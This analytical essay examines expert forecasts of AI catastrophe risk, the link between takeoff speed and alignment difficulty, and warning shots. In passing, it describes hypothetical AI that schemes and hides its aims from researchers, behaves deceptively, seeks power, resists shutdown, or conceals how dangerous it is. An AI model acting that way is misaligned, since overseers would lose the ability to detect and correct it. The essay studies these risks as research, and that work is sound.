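| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | AI researchers do years of work in months or even days |
| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take an experienced person a day | Almost all of those that take five days | Better than every human freelancer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |

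Panelists consider which scenario matches reality best, even if some of its details are wrong. "Slow" therefore also covers a world in which AI barely improves, and "rapid" covers one in which it advances far beyond what the scenario describes.

### The risk in each scenario

The institute ran Wave 9 from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It defined a global catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by the end of that period, which would now mean over 800 million deaths.

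This threshold is lower than extinction, but it excludes a permanent loss of human control in which few people die, as well as most political disasters. In the same wave, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Someone could call that a catastrophe if it proved permanent, but the figures below would not include it.

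The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe by three dates.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right only for the two later dates. The ratio for 2030 is sensitive to small changes in the slow-progress median, and a median of 0.05% would have made it 20. The gap grows from about 1 percentage point in 2030 to 8 in 2100.

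Even for 2100, the typical expert may not think that rapid progress multiplies the risk by five. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.5%, 2% and 8% under slow progress, and at 10%, 4% and 16% under rapid progress. The medians are 2% and 10%, as in the survey, but two of the three think rapid progress only doubles the risk.

The institute avoided this problem when it calculated AI's share of all catastrophic risk. It first divided each person's estimate of the risk from AI by their estimate of the risk from any cause, and then took the median of those shares. For catastrophes by 2100, the median share was about 30% under slow progress and 67% under rapid progress.

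For rapid progress, the median risk from any cause was 15%, and subtracting the 10% for AI leaves about 5% for everything else. For slow progress, if the 2% for AI is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, which also leaves about 5%. Medians can't strictly be subtracted this way, but the figures suggest that experts expect AI to add to the other dangers without making them much larger or smaller.

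The shares also depend on how people classify disasters. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial, separate risks. Two people could therefore agree on the chance of a terrible pandemic and still report different AI risks.

### Combining the scenarios

A single figure for the century requires the probability of each scenario as well as the risk in it. In Wave 1, in the summer of 2025, the experts' average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute's summary of Wave 9 gives no risk for the moderate scenario. If that risk lies somewhere between the other two, the law of total probability gives these limits:

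Lowest: 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 2% + 0.23 × 10% = 3.8%

Highest: 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 10% + 0.23 × 10% = 7.8%

The missing figure accounts for the full width of this range. But the true average of the experts' beliefs could lie well outside it, because the calculation combines average weights with median risks. The law of total probability works for one person's beliefs, or for a panel if each person's total risk is calculated before averaging, but not for medians taken separately. An invented panel of three experts, with slow and moderate progress merged into one scenario, shows how large the error can be.

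| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk otherwise | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.24% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 2% | 3.6% |
| C | 44% | 60% | 20% | 37.6% |

The average chance of rapid progress is 23%, and the median risk is 10% with rapid progress and 2% without it. Weighting the two risks by the chance of each scenario gives 3.8%, the lower limit above. That is close to B's total but well below the average of the three totals, which is 13.8%.

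Part of the difference comes from correlation, because C gives rapid progress the highest probability and also sees the most risk in it. If all three had given rapid progress a 23% chance, the average total would be 11.1%, so the correlation adds 2.7 percentage points. The rest comes mainly from using medians, which don't reflect how high C's risk estimates are. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the mean answer to the general extinction question was more than three times the median, so LEAP's mean could plausibly be far above its median too.

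The weights were also collected about nine months before the risks, and some panelists answered only one of the two waves. Over that time, experts came to expect more from AI. When the institute repeated a 2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040, the average forecast among experts who answered both times had risen by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

A reader who now rules out slow progress and gives rapid progress a 40% chance would get a total between 5.2% and 10%. The missing risk for the moderate scenario then matters even more, because that scenario has 60% of the weight. The range assumes that the risk in each scenario is unchanged, but the evidence that changed the reader's weights might reasonably change those risks too.

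### A question about votes

The survey asked what *percentage of LEAP panelists* would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, so the average expert's 23% for the rapid scenario may not be a probability. Murphy and colleagues originally reported it as the chance of a world most like that scenario.

Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and the pseudonymous writer titotal explained it in a post there in December 2025. The report had mixed up three things: the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, and the share of panelists who will give that answer.

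Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel's most common answer has a 90% chance of being "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. They should then put the probability of the most common answer being "rapid" at 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

Suppose the forecaster expects 85% of panelists to vote "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% to do so otherwise. The average share, weighted by the probability of each case, is 35%. This is the best answer under the institute's scoring rule, which penalizes the square of the error. If the rule penalized the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share expected in the more likely case.

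We therefore can't infer the probability of rapid progress from the survey's 23% without knowing how forecasters expected panelists to answer. With the 85% and 20% just used, an answer of 23% implies that rapid progress is only about 5% likely. If the forecaster instead expected 60% of panelists to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 5% otherwise, the same answer would imply 33%. Using these probabilities in the calculation that gave 3.8% changes the result to 2.4% and 4.6%, respectively.

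Many respondents probably didn't answer the question as written. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading it. According to titotal's post, the question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what respondents were being asked. If everyone had given their own probability of rapid progress, the original report would have been right by accident, but nobody knows how many did.

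The institute corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". It defended the question itself, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but that it can count votes and reward accurate forecasts. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that even a panelist who would call progress rapid whatever happened could usefully predict the others' answers. Karger also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence.

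The last point is fair, and titotal accepts it. But the defence of the question doesn't help anyone who needs a probability. Someone who expects half the panel to vote "rapid" might think rapid progress is 50% likely and that the panel will recognize it, or might think panelists will answer at random. In titotal's view, a better survey would ask for the probability directly and add a question about the panel that the institute can score.

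Karger and colleagues come closer to this in their economics survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match. On average, economists gave slow progress 38.6%, moderate 47.4% and rapid 14.0%. Weighting LEAP's risks for 2100 by these probabilities gives a total risk between 3.1% and 6.9%. The economists' answers are at least probabilities, but the calculation combines their timelines with another group's risk estimates.

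The economics survey avoided that problem by asking each participant for the probability of every scenario, a forecast for each scenario and an overall forecast. The researchers then contacted participants whose answers were inconsistent so that they could revise them. They found that most of the experts' disagreement about the economy came from different views of what highly capable AI would do, not how soon it would arrive. The same analysis of catastrophe forecasts would show how much of the disagreement about risk comes from disagreement about timelines.

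### Whether AGI arrives, and when

In Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the LEAP panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

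The median expert gave the first part an 80% chance. For the second, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters also gave the first part 80%, and their median year for the second was 2047.

The dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so 2050 is not the date by which the typical expert thinks AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying the two parts gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The even-odds date falls in the late 2050s. (These figures combine two medians, so they only approximate any one expert's view.)

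The same figures cast more doubt on the 23% for rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, so anyone who thought that 23% likely should give AGI a similar chance by about the same date. Yet in Wave 8 the median expert gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, even though experts had become more impressed by AI in the meantime. The comparison isn't exact, because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians. A world could also match the rapid scenario best without quite meeting the definition of AGI. Still, the simplest explanation is that many people had answered the question about votes as it was written.

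The slow scenario restricts progress only until 2030, and most experts in Wave 8 expect AGI later in the century, so the 2% risk under slow progress includes many futures in which AGI arrives. Suppose slow progress to 2030 leaves a 70% chance of AGI before 2100. Even if those futures accounted for all of the 2%, the risk given a late AGI would be less than 3%. On this reading, the panel's figures imply that AGI arriving after 2030 is much safer than the rapid scenario. Lifland's estimates fall proportionally far less, from 60% for AGI in the late 2020s to 45% for AGI after 2060, although they concern existential catastrophe.

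### Speed, or what speed reveals

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt. Some thought that smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. These reasons concern the effects of speed, but the forecasts compare worlds that could differ in many other ways, and the fivefold gap includes the effects of those differences too.

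Some of the gap may arise because rapid progress means living with powerful AI for longer. Suppose the 10% risk under rapid progress is spread evenly over the 70 years from 2030 to 2100. Suppose also that under slow progress, equally powerful AI arrives in 2060 and carries the same yearly risk. The risk by 2100 is then just under 6%, because people spend 40 years with such AI instead of 70. If there is also a 25% chance that it doesn't arrive by 2100, the risk falls to 4.4%. The drop from 10% to 4.4% is about 70% of the gap between 10% and 2%, even though the example assumes nobody uses the extra years to make AI safer.

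Rapid progress would also be evidence about the world, as late arrival is in Lifland's table. It would suggest that powerful systems are easy to build and that governments were unable or unwilling to restrain developers. An expert told to assume rapid progress should take this into account, which raises the forecast even if speed itself does no harm.

The fivefold gap therefore doesn't show how much a deliberate delay would reduce the risk. To measure that, the institute would have to ask how likely catastrophe is if AI is on course for the rapid scenario but governments hold it to the slow one until 2030.

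Policymakers would also have to consider the benefits that a slowdown could sacrifice. Wave 10, which ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026, applied the same scenarios to AI's benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert puts US life expectancy in 2100 at 95 years under rapid progress and 85 under slow. The forecasts for combined annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 are 500,000 under rapid progress and 1.65 million under slow. An expert can make these forecasts and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, because a median forecast of 95 years barely depends on how bad the worst tenth of futures would be.

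## A dispute over whether slow takeoff goes with hard alignment

LEAP's panelists thought rapid progress was more dangerous partly because it gives people less time to adapt. How much the lost time matters depends on how hard alignment is, which could differ between worlds with fast and slow takeoff. If alignment is usually hard when takeoff is fast, people would have a hard problem and little time to solve it. The lost time would matter less if alignment is usually easy in those worlds.

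Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt discussed whether slow takeoff goes with hard alignment in September 2025, in the comments on Raemon's (2025) LessWrong post *The title is reasonable*, which defended the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greenblatt disagreed with the book mainly because AI systems might do a huge amount of alignment research before anyone builds superintelligence. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought developers were very unlikely to get that much research from AI systems without pausing or slowing down. Greenblatt replied with a rough calculation, and Lifland objected that it left out a correlation.

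### Greenblatt's calculation

The calculation starts with an AI that is capable and trustworthy enough to take over all safety research. Its developer spends 5% of its resources on safety and 95% on making AI more capable. Greenblatt assumes that 20 years of work by more than 100,000 such AIs would solve alignment for good, provided they finish before AI capability rises by another three standard deviations.

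At 40 times human speed, 20 years of work takes six months. Greenblatt thought it 65% likely that AI would advance through the three steps in less time than that. But the AIs doing the research also improve, working perhaps three times as fast after one step and ten times as fast after two, so about three weeks might be enough. Greenblatt guessed that this stage had an 80% chance of going well. That estimate excludes the risk that the original AI is untrustworthy, which Greenblatt thought substantial.

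This calculation allows for uncertainty about takeoff speed but keeps the 20 years fixed. Earlier in the thread, Greenblatt had mentioned a million AIs working for 100 years each, which is 50 times as much labor. When Habryka pointed out the difference, Greenblatt said it was within the margin of error for how much labor alignment needs.

Lifland objected that this second uncertainty is probably linked to takeoff speed. The 5% share helps explain why, because it gives safety one hour of work for every 19 that go into capabilities. If the next step in capability takes twice as much labor, takeoff is slower and safety researchers get twice as much labor before that step. They succeed if alignment for that step needs less than a nineteenth of the labor that capabilities need. Anything that makes both kinds of research harder in the same proportion therefore slows takeoff without improving the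 odds of success.

### Shared obstacles or a simple core

Greenblatt restated Lifland's argument with an example. If researchers can learn little about how large systems behave from small experiments and theory, capabilities researchers make less progress per hour of work, so takeoff is slow. Alignment researchers face the same obstacle and need more hours, so slow takeoff goes with hard alignment, and fast takeoff with easy alignment. Lifland agreed with this version and added that much alignment work that relies on existing methods seems to succeed or fail along with capabilities work.

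Greenblatt mostly accepted the argument but gave a reason for a link in the other direction. There might be a small, simple core to intelligence that researchers could find largely from first principles. Finding it would take little labor, so takeoff would be fast, and Greenblatt thought alignment would then be harder, but didn't explain why in the comment. One possible reason is that a system built on this core might have little in common with earlier systems, so years of safety research on them would be much less useful.

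The two of them were therefore closer than "dispute" suggests. Both thought that shared obstacles create a positive correlation between slow takeoff and hard alignment, and Lifland called Greenblatt's counterexample a good point. Neither said how strong the correlation was. (Greenblatt also mentioned a correlation in people's *beliefs* about the two, which is a separate matter.)

In another exchange in the thread, Greenblatt thought AI researchers might make good progress on capabilities while their safety work went badly wrong, because capabilities work gives clearer feedback. A scheming AI hides its real aims and tries to avoid detection, so researchers can't easily tell whether they have fixed it. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah expected the two kinds of work to succeed or fail together more often. Greenblatt had used an example in which exactly one of them goes badly wrong in 20%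 of worlds, and Shah thought this was far too high unless the two problems differed in some important structural way. Shah agreed that capabilities work has better feedback today, but expected much of that advantage to disappear once the systems that alignment researchers want to study exist.

People who say that fast takeoff makes alignment harder often mean only that it leaves less time. Less time reduces how much work researchers can do, but alignment difficulty is how much work they need to do. A forecaster who has already reduced the available labor for a fast takeoff shouldn't also raise the required labor for the same reason. Greenblatt's simple core is different because it would raise the required labor.

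### How the correlation makes estimates more extreme

Greenblatt didn't see why the correlation should make the estimate more extreme. Lifland replied that slow takeoff helps and hard alignment hurts, so when they occur together their effects partly cancel. More worlds then end up near the middle, and fewer are very favorable or very unfavorable. This raises the chance of success if the middle world is a success and lowers it if the middle world is a failure.

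A small model shows the effect. Let S be the logarithm of the safety labor available and D the logarithm of the labor needed, so that alignment succeeds when S is greater than D. Suppose both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and S is higher by m on average. If ρ is the correlation between them, the standard deviation of S − D is √(2 − 2ρ), and:

P(success) = Φ(m / √(2 − 2ρ))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. In base-10 logarithms, a standard deviation of 1 is a factor of ten, which is modest given that Greenblatt's margin of error included a factor of 50. A margin of 0.5 means that the typical supply of labor is about three times the typical need.

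A positive ρ means that slow takeoff goes with hard alignment. The last column of the table uses the positive margin again and shows what happens if takeoff is fast, with S one standard deviation below its average.

| Correlation | Success, margin 0.5 | Success, margin −0.5 | Margin 0.5, after learning that S is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 61% | 39% | 12% |
| 0 | 64% | 36% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 50% |
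| 0.8 | 79% | 21% | 69% |

A correlation of 0.8 moves the optimist from 64% to 79% and the pessimist from 36% to 21%. Their average stays at 50%, but the gap between them roughly doubles, even though they agree about the correlation. Someone with a margin of zero stays at 50% whatever the correlation.

Lifland proposed two changes to Greenblatt's calculation, treating D as uncertain and correlating it with S, which have opposite effects on the chance of success. If D is fixed and S has a standard deviation of 1, an 80% chance of success implies a margin of 0.84. Making D as uncertain as S, but independent of it, lowers the chance to 72%. A correlation of 0.5 brings it back to exactly 80%, and a correlation of 0.8 raises it to 91%. Greenblatt's original figure could therefore be about right even though it leaves out both changes.

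The sign of the correlation matters much more to someone who learns how fast takeoff will be. Before they learn this, changing the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the chance of success only from 61% to 69%. After they learn that takeoff is fast, the same change raises it from 12% to 50%. A fast takeoff means less labor is available, but it also suggests that less labor is needed if the correlation is positive, and that more is needed if it is negative.

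### Does slow takeoff mean a longer wait?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for predicting a slow takeoff, makes a similar argument about takeoff speed and timelines. In his view, a slow takeoff would bring AI's effects sooner, because gradual improvement produces useful systems well before AGI, and these speed up research, including research on AI. If AI improves abruptly, researchers get little of this help until AGI arrives.

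Tom Davidson's model in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* includes this mechanism. In the model, takeoff runs from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point where it could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess is that closing this gap takes 10,000 times more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Davidson's timelines are shorter because the model counts the work that AI does along the way.

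In the LessWrong discussion about a general factor of doom, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's point but thought timelines depended mainly on how much training AGI requires. A high requirement would make AGI arrive both later and more gradually. On this view, slow takeoff brings AGI sooner for a given training requirement, but it is also a sign that the requirement is high.

Which effect is larger depends on how much the requirements vary. Suppose that in an abrupt world, AGI needs ten more years of research at today's pace, and AI does not speed up that research. In a gradual world, AGI needs 12 years of research at today's pace, but AI doubles the pace after the first four. The remaining eight years of work take four, so AGI arrives after eight years, two years earlier than in the abrupt world. If AGI in the gradual world needs 20 years of research instead, it arrives after 12 years, two years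 later than in the abrupt world. Christiano's effect shortens the wait in both gradual cases, but in the second the extra research outweighs it.

Part of the disagreement may also come from measuring different periods. Christiano's argument is about the approach to AGI, while many forecasts of takeoff speed begin at roughly human-level AI. AI could improve gradually up to human level, which would make human-level AI arrive sooner, and then improve very quickly after that.

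Settling how takeoff speed correlates with timelines would not settle whether early AGI is easier to align. If fast takeoff has a correlation of 0.5 with both early arrival and easy alignment, the correlation between early arrival and easy alignment could still be anything from −0.5 to 1. A forecaster who combines all three in one estimate has to specify that correlation too.

### Simulations of timelines and takeoff

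The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates timelines and takeoff together. It models AI automating first coding and then research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. It runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, so it can show whether early arrival and fast takeoff tend to occur together.

With Lifland's settings, they do. The project summarizes the force of takeoff with a ratio, b, which compares the time AI takes to double its contribution to research speed with the time the previous doubling took. The ratio counts only improvements in research taste after AI has fully automated AI research. When b is below 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. In 17% of all simulations, b is below about 0.7, the value in the group's earlier model. Among simulations that produce a superhuman coder in 2027, the share is 35%. (A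 superhuman coder matches a company's best programmers, but works 30 times as fast and in many copies.)

One of the project's two reasons for this is that some quantities, such as how much automation speeds up research, matter both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. A high value makes the coder arrive sooner and takeoff go faster. Christiano described the same mechanism, but here it links short timelines to fast takeoff because the model measures takeoff from a later point.

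The other reason is that the forecasters set the model to correlate how quickly AI improves at coding with how quickly it improves at research taste. That assumption may be sensible, but it builds in part of the link. Running the model without the correlation would show how much of the rise from 17% to 35% remains. Even then, the simulations would only show what follows from the group's other assumptions, many of which are intuitive guesses.

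Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, wasn't sure it had the sign right. In December 2025 he wrote that takeoff might be extremely fast if AGI came late, because developers would have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then. The methods that first reached AGI would probably also use that computing power inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement. This is a reason to doubt his earlier argument that a high training requirement means a gradual takeoff.

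The model includes how well AI can do AI research but not how hard AI is to align, so its results don't help determine whether Lifland's correlation is positive or negative.

### What METR's assessment adds

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress is about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI.

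Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Safety research often lacks these, so even a solid estimate of 2 might not apply to it.

In the timelines dispute, Christiano and Kokotajlo already agreed that AI can speed up research before AGI arrives, and the assessment supports this. It is much weaker evidence on whether worlds with low training requirements also have fast takeoffs, because it covers one company in one world. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That makes a fast takeoff more likely, but METR did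 not observe one.

Forecasters have nonetheless moved both estimates together. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace all human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. After the assessment, he, Lifland and their co-authors all thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano also now expects very rapid progress very soon. These changes show how forecasters interpret the evidence, and most of the forecasters had read the same report, so the changes don't independently confirm the link.

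For alignment, the important question is how much safety work researchers can do before AI reaches each new level of capability. If capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have half the time, so safety research must go twice as fast to get the same amount done.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra labor would explain the doubling. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes this matters about as much as labor, so labor must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Since easy discoveries also run out sooner, the increase today may be about tenfold, close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

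When ten times the labor produces twice the progress, each step in capability takes about five times as much labor. If AI helps safety researchers equally and they keep the same share of resources, they also get five times as much labor per step, even though takeoff takes less calendar time. In the model above, S would rise by 0.7. But if safety researchers also have to wait for experiments, they achieve less per hour and D rises too. A shortage of computing power for experiments would then be one of the shared obstacles Lifland had in mind.

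Cotra's calculation can't confirm that this happens in alignment research, and even for capabilities it uses an assumed relation between labor and experiments. The assessment also doesn't rule out Greenblatt's simple core. The speed-up METR found comes largely from AI helping with research, with no sign of a new theory of intelligence. Faster research might still lead to one, and Kokotajlo expects fundamentally new methods soon after automation greatly accelerates AI research.

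Comparing how much the same AI tools speed up alignment and capabilities research would be more informative, especially if someone repeated the comparison as the tools improved. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. That check could have replaced Greenblatt's assumed 5% with a real figure for one company, but it would not have shown how much alignment progress the computing power led to.

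## Forecasting catastrophe given a warning shot

Nobody can yet measure how hard it will be to align AI that far surpasses people, so forecasters look for events that would provide evidence about it. One such event is a warning shot, in which an AI system causes visible harm. A warning shot can raise estimates of the risk of catastrophe because it is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it can also lower them because it may provoke a response that reduces the danger.

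### Two effects that nearly cancel

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. A warning shot occurs in 60% of hard worlds and 20% of easy ones. Without a shot, the risk of catastrophe is 50% in hard worlds and 2% in easy ones. A shot makes people more careful and halves the risk, to 25% in hard worlds and 1% in easy ones.

Out of 100 such worlds, 40 have a warning shot, and alignment is hard in 30 of those. Given a warning shot, the probability that alignment is hard is therefore 75%, and the risk of catastrophe is 0.75 × 25% + 0.25 × 1%, or 19%. The other 60 worlds have no warning shot, and alignment is hard in only 20 of them, so the risk is 1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 2%, or 18%.

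The forecast is therefore slightly higher with a warning shot (19%) than without one (18%), although the response to the shot halves the risk in each kind of world. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it happens because hard alignment makes both warning shots and catastrophes more likely. If nobody responded to the shot, it would only be evidence that alignment is hard, and the forecast would be 38% instead of 19%. The closeness of the 19% and 18% forecasts depends on the numbers chosen. If the response cut the risk by a quarter instead of a half, the forecast after a shot would be 28.5%.

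Neither 19% nor 18% is the risk we would face if somebody *caused* a warning shot, or prevented one. Staging a frightening but harmless demonstration, for example, would not make alignment any harder, so the chance of a hard world would stay at 50%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for an event that somebody brings about:

P(C | shot) = 0.75 × 25% + 0.25 × 1% = 19%

P(C | do(shot)) = 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 1% = 13%

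| | Warning shot | No warning shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment is hard, after learning this | 75% | 33% |
| Risk after learning this | 19% | 18% |
| Risk if somebody made this happen in every world | 13% | 26% |

Someone who took the middle row as a measure of what warning shots do would conclude that they are useless or slightly harmful. The bottom row shows that they prevent half of all catastrophes. (For a staged event, 13% is probably too hopeful, because people who know it was staged may not respond as strongly.)

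A warning shot can also be evidence that catastrophe is less likely. The most dangerous systems may be the best at hiding that they are dangerous, in which case hard worlds would produce fewer warnings. If shots occurred in 20% of hard worlds and 60% of easy ones, the forecast probability of catastrophe would be 7% after a shot and 34% without one. Causing a shot would still have the same effect as before.

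*My p(doom) is 17.42, here's why* gives another reason for optimism. People in AI safety had long feared that AI would jump from harmless to capable of killing everyone, leaving no time to react. The essay argues that a year of warning shots has disproved this. That is too strong, since a jump could still come later, but a series of small incidents is some evidence of a gradual takeoff. The same incident can therefore be evidence both that alignment is difficult and that takeoff will be gradual.

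### The conditional-trees study

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for events that would change people's minds about AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. Interviewees then named events that would shift this estimate substantially and that they thought were at least 10% likely. In some cases they judged this likelihood assuming that an earlier event had happened. Most interviews traced one path of growing danger through three dates. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

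The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with exact rules for deciding the outcome. It used quick forecasts to narrow the list, then gave the most promising questions, and a few others for comparison, to eight superforecasters and 11 experts. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 16.8%. For each event, participants gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of extinction if it did.

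Four of the events resemble warning shots. In the table, a multiplier of 2 means that the risk doubles if the event happens.

| Event | Superforecasters: chance, multiplier | Experts: chance, multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting, moving freely, going online, or getting housing or jobs | 16%, 13.4 | 37%, 1.9 |
| By 2030, after a costly incident, developers or experts conclude that a top lab's AI behaved deceptively | 32%, 3.2 | 66%, 1.1 |
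| By 2050, developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI after it seeks power | 38%, 2.4 | 54%, 1.4 |
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 6%, 23.2 | Not asked |

Every average multiplier is above 1, so on average both groups would be more worried after any of these events. But the 13.4 comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who gave the first event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven had an average multiplier of about 1. Three of them would not have changed their estimates, and one would have lowered theirs. They may have thought the event was weak evidence, or expected a response that would offset the bad news.

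The experts' multipliers are smaller partly because they thought the events more likely, so their estimates of extinction already included much of the bad news. The probability that an event happens and extinction follows can't exceed the total probability of extinction, so the multiplier can't exceed 1 divided by the chance of the event. Someone who gives the deception incident a 66% chance can't have a multiplier above about 1.5, while a 0.5% chance allows a multiplier as high as 200 if the person's initial estimate of extinction is low enough.

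Forecasts can shift as much when a warning shot doesn't happen as when it does. The experts' average multiplier was 1.4 if developers had to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050, and 0.6 if they did not. Applied to the group's average of about 17%, these give 24% and 10%. Only five experts answered this question. McCaslin and colleagues did not ask respondents whether the links they had in mind were causal, so the gap between 24% and 10% belongs in the middle row of the earlier table and doesn't imply that these experts think a shutdown would make extinction more likely.

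The last event differs from the others because it counts only if a panel of experts finds that the response afterwards has not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. Forecasters still get the bad news but have little reason to hope that the response will help, as in the invented example when nobody responds and the forecast rises to 38%. (A later study of 272 experts also specifies society's response in advance.) The multiplier of 23.2 again depends heavily on one person's strong opinion. Without a matching question about a million deaths followed by an effective response, we can't tell how much of the multiplier comes from the deaths and how much from the failed response.

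These figures also can't be combined by multiplying them. For example, 13.4 times 23.2 is a 311-fold increase, which would take the superforecasters' 0.25% to 78%. The researchers avoided this by asking seven of the superforecasters about every combination of four events: the first, third and fourth in the table, and a finding that pathogens capable of causing extinction will soon be feasible. The seven estimated that the risk would rise by a factor of 10.7 if all four happened and fall to 0.3 times the starting figure if none did.

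Four bad events together have a smaller multiplier than one of them alone, partly because the multipliers were calculated differently. The 23.2 is an average of individual multipliers, so one person with a very low starting estimate can dominate it. For the combinations, the researchers averaged everyone's probabilities first and then divided. Two superforecasters had also raised their estimates by then, one of them from 1% to 4.2%, which increased the denominator.

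Conditional forecasts like these are hard to make. Participants' first answers often violated the law of total probability, and the survey prompted them to revise. Nobody knows yet how accurate such forecasts are over decades.

### How likely is a major harm event?

In Wave 9 of its LEAP expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event, such as an accident or attack, would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%.

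Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031, and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Since experts gave a 62% chance that it happens, their overall estimates are roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

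These causes would not be equally informative. A plane crash caused by faulty AI software could kill more than 50 people and provide almost no evidence about whether superhuman AI will pursue its developers' aims. An AI system that caused the same number of deaths while resisting shutdown would provide much more evidence, but both events would count as warning shots.

The published results of Wave 9 don't include an estimate of the risk of catastrophe given a harm event, and calculating one from them can be misleading. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would also count as a harm event, because it would kill more than 50 people. If someone gives such a catastrophe a 3% chance by 2050 and a harm event a 62% chance, the risk of catastrophe given a harm event must be 3% divided by 62%, or 4.8%. The increase from 3% to 4.8% follows from the definitions alone, so it doesn't show how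 a smaller accident would change the risk. A question about warning shots would have to specify that the smaller event happened before any catastrophe.

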